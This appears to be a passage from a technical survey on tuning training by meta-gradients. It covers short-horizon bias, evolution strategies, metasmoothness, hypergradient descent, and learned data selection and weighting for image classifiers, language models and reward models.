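Two weights are enough to produce the bias: a steep one with h = 1 and a shallow one with h = 0.01. Only the steep weight has noise, which keeps the arithmetic short. The loss is the sum of ½hA over both weights, leaving out a constant that training cannot change. Suppose training has used α = 0.5 long enough that the steep weight jitters around its minimum with A = 1/3, while the shallow weight is still 10 units from its minimum, so its A is 100. The loss is 0.667, and the outer loop must now either keep the rate or cut it.

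| Learning rate from here on | Loss after 10 steps | Loss after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.619 | 0.170 |
| 0.05 | 0.563 | 0.316 |

Over ten steps the lower rate does better, because it quickly settles the steep weight. Over 500 steps it does worse, because the shallow weight has covered only about a fifth of its distance. Using the high rate for 500 steps and then the low one for 50 works much better, bringing the loss down to 0.017. No ten-step comparison would show this, since the low rate looks better from the start.

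Wu and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on a quadratic with 1,000 weights. Choosing the learning rate and momentum at each step to minimise the loss after that step gave a final loss of 63.86. The best fixed settings gave 42.19, and a schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 gave 4.25. The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature. On a quadratic without noise, or with the same curvature and noise in every direction, choosing one step at a time is also best for the whole run.

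Neural-network training has both ingredients. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues tuned a decaying learning rate over horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. They used far more computation than would be practical, to rule out a poorly optimized outer loop as the explanation for their results. After 20,000 steps of training, the schedule tuned over 100 steps had a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule tuned over 20,000. The gap in classification error was less drastic. When they instead adjusted the learning rate during training, it soon fell so low that progress nearly stopped. When they tried to remove the noise by using a single batch for each look ahead, the rates became too high and training was unstable.

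Truncation can even reverse the gradient's direction. In 2018, Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate for a small network on MNIST, starting near the best value. The outer loop lowered the rate and worsened the results when unrolls were short, but raised the rate and improved the results when they were 1,000 steps or longer.

### Evolution strategies

A jagged loss becomes easier to descend if the outer loop blurs it. Instead of the validation loss V at one setting z, the outer loop can minimise the average of V over random settings near z, which has no cliffs. Evolution strategies (ES) estimate the gradient of this average without differentiating anything. In the common form given by Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, the estimate is

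ĝ = 1/(2σ²N) · Σ ε [V(z + ε) − V(z − ε)]

The sum runs over N random perturbations ε, each of which requires two training runs. A perturbation contains one number per metaparameter, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With a single metaparameter and a local slope g, the difference in the brackets is 2gε. Multiplying it by ε/(2σ²) gives gε²/σ². Since ε² equals σ² on average, the estimate equals g on average.

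ES can be less noisy than differentiation, even when both estimate the gradient of the same blurred loss. In 2021, Metz and colleagues illustrated this with the function 0.1 sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1, a shallow bowl covered in ripples. Increasing w makes the ripples finer and steeper, so exact slopes taken at random nearby points vary more. The ripples stay the same height, so the ES estimate, which uses only the function's values, doesn't get noisier.

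When Metz and colleagues trained a learned optimizer in 2018, the gradient from backpropagation at first had a variance about five orders of magnitude lower than the evolution strategies (ES) estimate. By the end of training, its variance was about twenty orders of magnitude higher than that of ES, which had stayed constant. They computed both estimates and averaged them, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

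ES gradient estimates get noisier as the number of metaparameters, d, grows. Each perturbation contributes ε(ε·g)/σ², which points along the random direction ε and equals the gradient g only on average. For a locally linear loss, the variance of this contribution, summed over the metaparameters, is d + 1 times the squared length of g. *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies* (Li, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) derives the same linear growth for a family of these estimators.

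Reducing the noise to the size of the gradient therefore takes about d perturbations, or 2d training runs. The 270,679 data weights that Engstrom and colleagues adjusted would require more than 540,000 runs, twice as many as nudging each weight separately. REPLAY computes the exact gradient with about as much compute as a few runs. ES thus loses most of the efficiency that made gradients attractive for the outer loop, although it can do its runs in parallel on many machines.

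*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues in partial defence that the difficulty depends on the problem's effective dimension, which may be far below the number of parameters. For instance, duplicating every input of a linear model doubles its parameters without making the task harder. This would help an outer loop if only a few combinations of its metaparameters mattered, but there is less reason to expect that when every training example has its own weight.

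### Persistent evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) require two complete training runs for each perturbation. Applying ES to short unrolls is quicker but brings back short-horizon bias. Vicol and colleagues developed persistent evolution strategies (PES) to remove that bias while still updating the metaparameters after every unroll.

In truncated ES, all the perturbed copies of the model start each unroll from the same unperturbed weights. In PES, each copy continues from its own weights. At unroll k it draws a new perturbation ε(k), trains for a few steps with the metaparameters z + ε(k), and adds ε(k) to a running total:

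ξ(k) = ε(1) + ε(2) + … + ε(k)

The estimate then uses this total in place of the latest perturbation:

ĝ(k) = 1/(2σ²N) · Σ ξ(k) [L⁺(k) − L⁻(k)]

L⁺(k) and L⁻(k) are the losses during unroll k of two copies that have received opposite perturbations from the start.

The correction is easiest to follow with two unrolls and one metaparameter. Suppose that raising the metaparameter during the second unroll changes that unroll's loss at the rate g₂. Raising it during the first unroll changes the same loss at the rate g₁, because the second unroll inherits the weights. The true slope is g₁ + g₂. Truncated ES throws away the first perturbation and estimates g₂ alone, which may have the wrong sign. In PES, half the difference between the two losses is ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂, and multiplying by ε₁ + ε₂ gives

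ε₁²g₁ + ε₂²g₂ + ε₁ε₂(g₁ + g₂)

The two perturbations are independent, so the last term averages to zero. The other two terms average to σ²(g₁ + g₂), and dividing by σ² gives the true slope.

Vicol and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem in which short unrolls give a gradient of the wrong sign. Backpropagation never converged with unrolls of 1 or 10 steps and needed about 100 to move in the right direction, while PES with 1,000 perturbed copies did almost as well as the exact gradient. They also tuned a learning-rate schedule for 5,000 steps of training on MNIST, where PES found a good schedule and truncated ES settled on a poor one. PES also worked when they replaced the loss with validation accuracy, which has no useful gradient because it changes in jumps.

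PES introduces its own error when the outer loop changes the metaparameters between unrolls, because each copy's weights then come partly from older settings. Small outer steps keep this error small. The running total also adds noise, because the cross term ε₁ε₂(g₁ + g₂) averages zero but varies from sample to sample, and a long run has many such terms. Li and colleagues avoid these cross terms by drawing one perturbation at the start of a run and reusing it in every unroll, which makes the product ε²(g₁ + g₂). Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that this gives the lowest variance in their family of estimators, and in their experiments it converged up to 60 times faster than the alternatives. The noise still grows with the number of metaparameters. PES is still used to train learned optimizers, for example in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien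 and colleagues, 2026).

### Metasmoothness

ES smooths the results of a training run without changing the run itself. The alternative is to change the run so that its exact gradient becomes useful. Engstrom and colleagues needed to do this because REPLAY often returned infinite meta-gradients when applied to standard training routines.

The approach starts from β-smoothness, a definition in optimisation theory. A function f is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. A gradient step of size 1/β then lowers f by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2β), so a small β allows long, safe steps. Nobody can check this condition at every setting of a training run. If the check relied on computed meta-gradients, it would also be hard to tell a rough loss from numerical error.

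Metasmoothness avoids both problems by using only three training runs, with metaparameters z, z + δv and z + 2δv, where v is a chosen direction and δ a small number. With f for the loss after training, the first two runs give the slope Δ(z) = [f(z + δv) − f(z)]/δ, and the last two give Δ(z + δv) in the same way. The measure is

|Δ(z + δv) − Δ(z)| / δ

and a low value means that the loss is smooth.

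A result such as 200 is hard to interpret and depends on which loss one measures. Engstrom and colleagues therefore compared the trained weights of the three models. A weight gets +1 if it moves in the same direction from the first model to the second and from the second to the third, and −1 if it turns back. The score is the average of these numbers, with each weight counted in proportion to the distance between its values in the first and third models. If one weight goes from 0 to 0.3 to 0.6 and another from 0 to 0.2 to 0.1, the score is (0.6 − 0.1)/0.7, or 0.71. In this version of the scale, higher is better and the maximum is 1.

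They applied the score to ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The metaparameters were the pixel values of 1,000 training images, about 3 million numbers in all, which they shifted in a random direction. Standard training routines were not metasmooth. The researchers then tried combinations from a fixed menu of changes:

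- making the network wider and varying the batch size
- moving batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread, from after the nonlinear function to before it
- scaling down the outputs of the last layer

The position of batch normalization and the scaling of the outputs were crucial to metasmoothness, and greater width also helped consistently. To test whether metasmoothness matters in practice, Engstrom and colleagues followed meta-gradients to change the validation loss as much as they could. The higher a training routine's metasmoothness, the more they could change the loss.

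The most accurate routines were not always smooth, but the smoothest came close to the best accuracy. In a later experiment on the same task, a smooth routine classified 92.4% of test images correctly, compared with 92.8% for a standard one. The sensitivity experiments found that training is most efficient near the onset of instability, but they varied the learning rate, while Engstrom and colleagues also changed the network. Their results suggest that redesigning a network can make training smooth with less loss of performance than slowing the training would cause.

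Adam also has to be modified. It divides each update by √v, where v is a running average of the weight's squared gradients. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that the derivative of √v grows without bound as v approaches zero. Replacing √v with √(v + ε_root), where ε_root is a small positive constant, bounds the derivative. Engstrom and colleagues used ε_root = 10⁻⁷ when they selected training data for Gemma-2B, which limits the derivative to about 1,600. ε_root has to be tuned, because a much larger value made training less smooth. A peak learning rate that was much too high or too low had the same effect.

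Finding a smooth training routine still takes trial and error, using a score measured at one setting and in one direction. It also requires control over the routine, which ES does not. But where a smooth routine exists, the outer loop can use exact gradients to adjust millions of metaparameters at once.

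## Tuning learning rates and other hyperparameters by gradient

The simplest way to tune a learning rate by gradient is to adjust it during training, differentiating through one step at a time instead of the whole run. This method takes almost no extra memory or computation, and at least three groups of researchers have invented it independently.

### Hypergradient descent

Let g(t) be the gradient of the training loss L at the weights θ(t). One step of gradient descent with learning rate α is

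θ(t) = θ(t−1) − αg(t−1)

If we treat θ(t−1) as fixed, raising α slightly moves θ(t) in the direction −g(t−1). The chain rule then gives the effect on the loss at θ(t):

dL/dα = −g(t) · g(t−1)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. It is positive when successive gradients point in similar directions. The last step then stopped short, and a higher rate would have lowered the loss further. When the gradients point in opposite directions, the step overshot. Gradient descent on α therefore gives the update

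α ← α + κ g(t) · g(t−1)

where κ is the outer learning rate. The program uses the new α for its next step, on the assumption that the best rate changes little from one step to the next.

Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues gave the method its present name in *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2017). They had rediscovered a rule from a largely neglected 1998 paper by Almeida and colleagues. Jacobs had used a related idea in 1988, adjusting learning rates by comparing the sign of each gradient with that of an average of earlier ones. In 1992 Richard Sutton also published work on adapting learning rates, which Schraudolph extended in 1999.

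The rule needs one stored copy of the previous gradient and one dot product per step. It can use the training loss because the learning rate, unlike the strength of a regularisation penalty, does not appear in that loss.

In the earlier single-weight example with loss θ², the learning rate rises and then falls. Training starts at θ = 1, where the gradient is 2, with α = 0.1 and κ = 0.2.

| Step | Learning rate used | Weight after the step | Gradient there | Product with previous gradient |
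|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.74 | −0.384 | −0.768 | −1.229 |
| 3 | 0.494 | −0.004 | | |

After the first step both gradients are positive, so the rate rises by 0.2 × 3.2 = 0.64. The second step overshoots the minimum, so the gradient changes sign and the rate falls by 0.246, to about 0.5, the best value for this loss. With the rate fixed at 0.1, the weight would still be at 0.512 after three steps.

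Baydin and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in real networks. Starting from 0.001, the learning rate for plain gradient descent climbed to about 0.05 on MNIST, then decayed towards zero. On CIFAR-10, with a larger image classifier called VGG, it reached about 0.025. Both networks did much better than with the rate fixed at 0.001, which was far too low. The gains were smaller with Adam, whose rate rose by 17% at most. On VGG, tuning Adam's rate lowered the training loss but left the validation loss unchanged.

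### A tuner for the tuner

Hypergradient descent replaces one learning rate with another, κ, which a developer still has to choose. In the example, κ = 0.001 would be too small to help, because α would never get above 0.109. With κ = 0.5, α would jump to 1.7 and then drop to −1.372, which would move the weight uphill. Baydin and colleagues used κ = 0.001 for plain gradient descent but between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ for Adam. They found that with a good κ the initial learning rate mattered little, so a developer could tune κ alone. They also suggested adjusting κ by its own gradient, then the rate of that adjustment, and so on, in the hope that each extra level would make the starting values matter less.

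In 2022, Chandra, Xie and colleagues built such stacks in *Gradient Descent*. Deriving each update by hand is tedious even for Adam, so they used automatic differentiation. After each step, training software normally discards its record of how it computed the new weights. Chandra and colleagues kept the short part of that record connecting the new weights to the hyperparameters, so the next backward pass computed the hyperparameters' slopes along with those of the weights. The technique also works for momentum settings. The paper received an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

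In their first experiments, Chandra and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST by plain gradient descent. The learning rate started at 0.01, and they used different update formulas to adjust it. They then trained a fresh network with the rate fixed at its final value.

| Formula adjusting the rate | Test error with tuning | Final learning rate | Test error of a new run fixed at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
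| None | 8.99% | 0.01 | |
| Gradient descent | 4.81% | 0.077 | 5.44% |
| AdaGrad | 4.85% | 0.084 | 5.17% |
| Adam | 4.86% | 0.454 | 2.80% |
| RMSProp | 4.52% | 0.592 | 2.52% |

Every tuner roughly halved the error. But their final learning rates differed by a factor of almost eight, and plain training at a fixed rate of 0.592 beat all four tuned runs. A developer who tried a few fixed rates, including 0.6, would probably have done better than any of the tuners.

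The tuners were more impressive on larger networks with bad starting hyperparameters. Chandra and colleagues trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from nine combinations of learning rate and momentum. Tuning matched or improved the final accuracy in all nine. The result was usually as accurate as with good starting settings, except when the learning rate and momentum were both too low or both too high. In a longer test, tuning matched the network designers' handmade schedule, which divides the learning rate by ten twice during training, and produced a similar pattern of decay. On a small language model trained on Tolstoy, tuning reduced perplexity from 8.71 to 6.51 when the initial learning rate was too low. When the initial rate was one an expert had chosen, tuning made little difference (5.41 with tuning and 5.27 without).

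Stacking made the starting values less important, as Baydin and colleagues had predicted. Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) measured this on MNIST in an earlier version of the work, also called *Gradient Descent*. Each added level reduced sensitivity to the starting value by about a factor of ten, with no further gain after five or six levels. Each level adds only 1–2% to the running time.

The regress does not disappear entirely, though. On networks larger than the MNIST one, training diverged if the upper-level values started too high. Chandra and colleagues therefore used much smaller upper-level values for learning rates that started at 0.001 or above than for those that started at 0.0001 or below. When the initial learning rate is far too high, training diverges before any tuner can correct the rate.

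### What the convergence theory proves

For a long time, hypergradient descent had little theory behind it. Chu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, provided the first rigorous analysis of how fast it converges. They treat the tuner as a player in a repeated game. At each step the tuner picks a P, which is either a learning rate or a matrix that rescales the gradient differently in different directions. Its score is the change in loss relative to the squared length of the gradient:

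h(P) = [L(θ − Pg) − L(θ)] / ‖g‖²

A more negative score means faster progress. The hypergradient update is gradient descent on this score, so by standard results from online learning, its regret ρ over K steps grows no faster than √K. The regret is the tuner's total score minus the total that the best fixed P, chosen in hindsight, would have had at the same points. The average regret per step, ρ/K, therefore shrinks towards zero.

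Chu and colleagues turn this into a bound on how far the loss can be above its minimum after K steps:

Δ² / (K(γ − ρ/K))

Here γ is the average progress per step that the best fixed P would have made, and Δ depends on how far the starting region extends from the minimum. For large K, the tuner does about as well as using the best fixed P from the start.

The bound is useful only once ρ/K falls below γ, which helps explain why the method has a reputation for instability. On a simple quadratic problem, the loss rose as high as 10³⁰ before converging quickly, and most users would have stopped the run long before then. The version that Chu and colleagues analyse avoids the spike with a null step. If an update would increase the loss, the program leaves the weights unchanged but still adjusts P. This requires one extra evaluation of the loss per step. Using AdaGrad to adjust P also shortens the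 unstable phase.

A stronger result shows that convergence can be superlinear near the minimum, meaning that each step removes a growing share of the remaining error. This requires that the curvature be positive in every direction and change smoothly, and that the tuner be free to choose the inverse Hessian as P. A single learning rate can match the inverse Hessian only if the curvature is the same in all directions, and a full matrix would be impossibly large for a neural network.

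All the proofs assume a convex loss and exact gradients, and neural-network training has neither. Assuming exact gradients is a major limitation because short-horizon bias arises only when there is noise. The experiments were also on convex problems. The best version of hypergradient descent solved 53 of 66 classification problems within 1,000 gradient evaluations each, compared with 37 for Adam and 58 for BFGS, a classical method that estimates the inverse Hessian. Chu and colleagues still chose the tuner's own rates from a grid of 20 combinations. They leave noisy and non-convex problems to future work.

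### Tuning millions of hyperparameters

Gradients should help most when there are millions of hyperparameters, because a grid search is impractical at that scale. In Lorraine and colleagues' language-model experiment, most of the 1.7 million hyperparameters were dropout rates, which set how often training randomly switches off each part of the network. Tuning them all gave a test perplexity of 66.1.

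But tuning only seven hyperparameters by the same method had already reached 66.4. Their starting values gave 71.9, so tuning those seven accounts for about 95% of the improvement. The starting values also beat grid search (94.6) and random search (81.5), which makes both weak baselines. Bayesian optimisation, at 69.3, is the more informative comparison.

Developers often add distorted copies of training images so that a classifier learns to ignore changes in scale or contrast, and they usually choose the distortions by hand. In the image experiment, Lorraine and colleagues trained a second network to produce them. It takes an image and random noise and returns an altered image. All 6,659 of its weights are hyperparameters, which the outer loop adjusts to lower the classifier's validation loss. This raised test accuracy by two percentage points.

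With this many hyperparameters, the outer loop can overfit the validation set just as the inner loop can overfit the training set. Lorraine and colleagues demonstrated this by tuning a separate penalty for each of a language model's 13 million weights, using only 10 training and 10 validation sequences of text. The validation loss fell almost to zero. The AlexNet experiment also overfit its 50 validation images.

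More validation data helps, but it leaves less for training. Lorraine and colleagues measured this trade-off with a simple classifier on MNIST. The usual practice of reserving about 10% of the data for validation worked well with one penalty for the whole model, but the best share was much larger with one penalty per weight. In that case, retraining the weights on all the data, with the tuned penalties fixed, became essential. Engstrom and colleagues also saw signs of overfitting when they adjusted 270,679 data weights using only a handful of target examples.

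### A learning-rate schedule from meta-gradients

Implicit differentiation cannot tune a learning rate, and hypergradient descent accounts only for the rate's effect on the next step. Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY to measure how the learning rate at each point in a training run affected the final model. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, setting the rate at evenly spaced points and interpolating linearly between them. They started with a flat schedule that was deliberately far from optimal. After each complete training run, they adjusted the rate at each point by a fixed amount in the direction the meta-gradient indicated.

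After 50 such updates, the schedule matched the best of more than 1,000 from a grid search. The schedules in the grid all rose to a peak and then fell, but differed in their starting, peak and final rates and in when they peaked. Engstrom and colleagues used 9,000 images to choose a schedule with each method, and another 1,000 to compare the two chosen schedules.

Each of the 50 updates requires several training runs, so comparing them directly with 1,000 trials overstates the reduction in compute. At five runs per meta-gradient, as in the earlier example of REPLAY, 50 updates would take at least 250 runs, at most a fourfold reduction from 1,000. The updates also have to run one after another, while a grid search can run on many machines at once. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using their method for small numbers of hyperparameters, especially ones that people have already tuned thoroughly.

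### Why developers still search

Baydin and colleagues hoped that hypergradient descent would become a standard tool. Chu and colleagues call it widely used, but they describe faster training of large models only as a potential benefit. Engstrom and colleagues noted that searching over a few standard options was still typical in 2025.

The main reason is probably that developers usually tune only a few numbers. Lorraine and colleagues suggest that random search works for up to about five hyperparameters and that Bayesian optimisation often works for up to a hundred. Both methods compare settings by the models they produce, so they avoid short-horizon bias if every trial runs to the end. They also work when the loss is too jagged for a gradient to be useful.

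When a full-size training run is too expensive to repeat, developers can sweep learning rates on several small models, fit a scaling rule to the best values, and use it to predict a good rate for the large model. Meta-gradients could replace the sweep, but this would save little because the small runs use a small share of the compute, and the scaling rule's prediction could still be wrong.

Hypergradient descent could adjust the learning rate during the large run for 1–2% more computation. But in a run that happens only once, a tuner that diverges or lowers the rate too early could waste the whole run's computation. Some evidence suggests that this risk is manageable. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lichtarge and colleagues that had encouraging results with a similar method on large sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one text into another.

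Gradients have a clearer advantage when there are too many settings to search, such as the separate learning rates and penalties that Engstrom and colleagues suggest for each layer of a language model. But tuning more settings doesn't always improve the model much. When Lorraine and colleagues went from seven hyperparameters to 1.7 million, perplexity improved by only 0.3.

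## Choosing training data by gradient

Training data gives a developer more separate choices than any other part of the setup, because the developer can leave out, use once or repeat each example. Developers usually make these choices in bulk, by writing filters by hand and tuning a few proportions between sources. With meta-gradients, they can judge each example by its effect on the trained model.

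### Turning a yes-or-no choice into a weight

Including an example in a training set is a yes-or-no choice, so gradient descent can't optimize it directly. Multiplying the loss on each example by a weight relaxes this into a continuous choice. A weight of 0 leaves the example out, 1 includes it once, and 2 has about the same effect as including it twice. Weights can also take values in between, so the final model's performance has a derivative with respect to each weight.

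A single training step shows what this derivative measures. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and two training examples, x = 2 and x = −1, each with the loss ½(θ − x)². The developer wants θ to be 1, so the target loss is ½(θ − 1)². With both examples at weight 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the step moves θ to 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1, where the slope of the target loss is −0.9. Adding weight to the first example would move θ up at a rate of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so its meta-gradient is −0.9 × 0.2 = −0.18. For the second example it is −0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.09. More weight on the first example would therefore lower the target loss, and more weight on the second would raise it.

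For one step of gradient descent on any model, the derivative is −α times the dot product of the gradient of the example's loss and the gradient of the target loss after the step. An example helps if training on it moves the weights in a direction that lowers the target loss. Over a longer run, the backward recurrence also counts the example's effects on later steps.

### Raising and lowering the counts

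Engstrom and colleagues used this relaxation only to compute slopes, and kept whole copies of examples in the actual training set. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a random selection, recorded as a count for each candidate example.
2. Train a model on that selection as usual, but at one chosen step k add an extra term to the loss: the sum of zᵢ times the loss on example i, over all the candidates. Every zᵢ is 0, so the term doesn't change the model, but it gives the result a derivative with respect to each zᵢ.
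3. Compute these derivatives with REPLAY, using the trained model's loss on a small target set.
4. Pick a random share of the candidates. Add one copy of each example whose derivative is negative, and remove one copy if the derivative is positive and the count is above zero.
5. Train a new model on the revised selection and repeat.

The extra term covers candidates with a count of zero, so an example that drops out can return later. The drawback is that the method uses the slope at one step to estimate the example's effect throughout training. If an example helps early on but not near the end, its count may move the wrong way.

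The first test was DataComp-small, a competition in which all entrants train the same image-and-text model by the same procedure and choose only the data. The pool originally contained 12.8 million captioned images from the web, of which about 80% could still be downloaded. Engstrom and colleagues divided it into eight parts and updated one part at a time, so each meta-gradient gave slopes for more than a million examples. Their selection overtook the previous best entry within a few outer steps, and it beat that entry on the competition's 38 evaluation tasks by about as much as that entry had beaten random data.

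The second test involved selecting examples from a pool of 270,679 to train Gemma-2B to follow instructions. BBH is a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge. LESS is an earlier method that ranks examples by their estimated relevance to a target task.

| Training data | BBH accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
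| Selected by meta-gradient | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The gains are small. The BBH test has only 920 questions, so a gain of 1.5 percentage points is about 14 more correct answers, which is roughly one standard error of a single accuracy score. The MMLU result is more reliable because that test has 18,721 questions.

The target sets were also tiny, with 23 examples for BBH and 57 for MMLU, which helps explain the overfitting mentioned earlier. The gap between the loss on the target examples and the loss on separate validation examples widened as the selection went on. Engstrom and colleagues limited the overfitting by using a random half or quarter of the target set at each outer step and by using the validation examples to decide when to stop.

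Meta-gradients had a much larger effect when Engstrom and colleagues used them to make a classifier as bad as possible. Altering 1,000 of the 40,000 images in its CIFAR-10 training set reduced its accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, while the best earlier attack reduced it by less than one percentage point. They computed the changes on a training routine modified for metasmoothness, but the changes also worked on a standard, non-smooth routine, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

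### A network that rates data

Learning a separate count for each example provides no way to rate examples that arrive later. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network to rate any piece of text. The metaparameters are the network's 50 million weights, and their number doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

During meta-training, the DataRater scores each text in a batch, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A language model then trains on the weighted batch. After two of these training steps, the outer loop measures the model's loss on held-out text and differentiates back through both steps to update the DataRater. Calian and colleagues used eight language models of 400 million parameters each and averaged the updates. They restarted the models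 from time to time so that the updates would come from different stages of training. MixFlow-MG kept memory use manageable.

Once trained, the DataRater filters out the lowest-scoring texts. Calian and colleagues chose how much to discard by trying five proportions on a model with 50 million parameters, and the best proportion was also best for larger models. They trained a separate DataRater for each of three datasets: the Pile (the least filtered), a less-filtered version of C4, and C4 itself (the most filtered). The table shows how models with 1 billion parameters scored on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages.

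| Dataset | Share discarded | HellaSwag, all data | HellaSwag, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75% | 41.5% | 46.2% |
| C4, less filtered | 50% | 35.0% | 36.9% |
| C4 | 10% | 50.3% | 50.8% |

Filtering improved 73 of 84 results across the three datasets, four model sizes and seven measures. At best, it reduced the computation needed to match a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data by 46.6%, even after counting the computation used to score the text. Meta-training a DataRater takes 58.4% as much computation as training one such model, so even in the best case it saves computation overall only if at least two models are trained on the filtered data. That much computation is reasonable for a dataset that many models will use. On C4, which was already clean, the gains were small and some results got worse.

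Most of the low-scoring texts in the Pile were ones a person would also throw out, such as garbled characters, scanning errors, long tables of numbers and private encryption keys.

### Learned weights for reward models

A reward model scores answers to a prompt, and developers use those scores to train language models to give answers people prefer. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. These judgements vary a lot in quality, which makes reward models a good test of data weighting.

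Driss and colleagues started with 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where people vote on the answers of competing language models. Their target set contained 6,796 pairs of answers to science, mathematics and coding (STEM) questions. They gave each comparison a continuous weight and adjusted the weights by meta-gradient. Training with these weights gave a loss of 0.578 on separate STEM pairs, about 15% lower than training without them. TRAK, the best of three methods that estimate each example's contribution and discard the lowest-ranked, reached 0.619. In another experiment with the same data and target, weighting reduced the loss from 0.663 to 0.557.

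The selection methods are more efficient when compute is limited. In two of the compute comparisons, the learned weights needed four or five passes through training, or roughly 50 to 60 GPU-hours, to reach a loss that no method using less compute could match.

A developer with good STEM data could also train on all of it. Driss and colleagues compared this with reserving 250 pairs as the target and adding the rest to the training set. They tested several sizes of STEM dataset, and reserving the pairs gave a lower test loss at every one.

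Weighting also made cheap labels from a language model useful. Driss and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge the same pairs of answers, and it agreed with the human voters 68% of the time. Adding 110,000 of its judgements to 45,000 human ones without weights made the reward model worse than using the human ones alone, but the same mixture with learned weights gave the best result of all.

#### How far to differentiate

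Driss and colleagues mostly used ten segments, or about 120 steps each in a run over all 155,577 comparisons. They got much worse results from segments of one or a few steps. Calian and colleagues, however, had tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps and found that two worked about as well as four or eight.

These results are compatible, since eight steps is still a very short segment. The tasks also differ. Garbled text probably harms a model within a step or two, while the value of an ordinary comparison for judging STEM answers may take longer to show. A shared scorer can also average out noise over many texts, but separate weights cannot. Training a DataRater with segments of 100 steps would help settle the question, but nobody has reported doing this yet.

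#### Reusing the weights

Driss and colleagues also tested a weighting rule with only 4,609 parameters. An existing embedding model turns the prompt and the two answers into a list of 4,608 numbers, φ. The weight is

w = log(1 + exp(a · φ + b))

where the outer loop learns the list a and the single number b. The formula keeps the weight positive. This rule did about as well as learning a separate weight for each of roughly 45,000 comparisons.

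Weights learned separately for each example can be reused to train larger models, but the rule can also weight new data. Driss and colleagues learned the rule with a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 45,000 Arena comparisons and 5,000 STEM pairs. They then used it to weight all the Arena comparisons, most of which had not been used to learn it, and trained reward models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All three did better than without weights. If this holds for much larger models, developers could run the compute-intensive outer loop on a small model, though a 14-fold increase in model size is a modest test of that.

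The outer loop can also use objectives that work badly as training losses. For example, a reward model can be used to rank language models by their average score. Driss and colleagues measured how well these rankings agreed with those from human votes, using a correlation for which 1 is perfect agreement. Ordinary training gave 0.541, and training directly on a smooth version of the correlation gave 0.325. Ordinary training with data weights tuned for the correlation gave 0.625.

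### Why learned scorers often disappoint

Earlier attempts to learn data weights often did no better than using all the data. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (Du, Zhao and Li, 2026) traces part of the problem to competition between examples. Each example has a match score, which measures how well its gradient matches the target gradient. When the weights are divided by their total, an example gains weight only if its score is above the current weighted average. Suppose three examples have equal weights and scores of 3, 2 and 1. The average is 2, so the first example gains weight, the third loses it and the second stays the same. This raises the average above 2, so the second example starts to lose weight too. If the scores never changed, the first example would end up with all the weight.

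In practice the scores do change, but a single image in a batch of 64 or 256 still accounted for between a twentieth and a quarter of the total score. The outer gradient then depends on very few examples and becomes noisy. Du and colleagues improved results by an average of 5.49% over training without selection by using larger batches and giving the scorer inputs that compare each example with the training and validation data. Either change alone made little or no difference.

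In *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, Du, Li and Yang (2026) found a similar failure when they used an existing approximation to the two-loop problem to train scorers for language-model data. Most weights shrank towards zero, and after some initial progress, further training made the scorer worse at telling good examples from bad. It also learned superficial features that stopped working on new data.

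Their replacement drops the outer gradient. They train one model on the training data alone and another on the training data plus the target set. An example is valuable if the second model has a lower loss on it than the first, and the scorer learns to predict this difference. They trained the scorer on 50,000 examples and used it to select data for Llama-2-7B from a pool of 197,000. The model's average accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems was 23.9%, compared with 21.3% when LESS selected the data and 15.2% when it was selected at random. They did not test exact meta-gradients over long segments, which might have done better, but their results show that some of the benefit of data selection is available without differentiating through training.

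### What the target set decides, and who chooses it

In all these methods, success means low loss on a target set that people chose. For DataComp, Engstrom and colleagues took target examples from 27 of the 38 evaluation tasks and kept them separate from the test examples. The result shows that meta-gradients can find data for known tasks. A developer of a general-purpose model has to decide which tasks should represent all the others.

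Calian and colleagues avoided choosing particular tasks by taking their held-out text from the dataset they were filtering. This means that whoever assembled the dataset determines what counts as good text. A DataRater for the less-filtered C4 learns to select text that helps a model predict more of the same text, including the junk. People had cleaned the standard C4 with hand-written rules, which reflected a different idea of good text. Models with 1 billion parameters trained on the standard C4 beat those trained on the DataRater's selection on all six measures reported for both, scoring 50.3% on HellaSwag compared with 36.9%.

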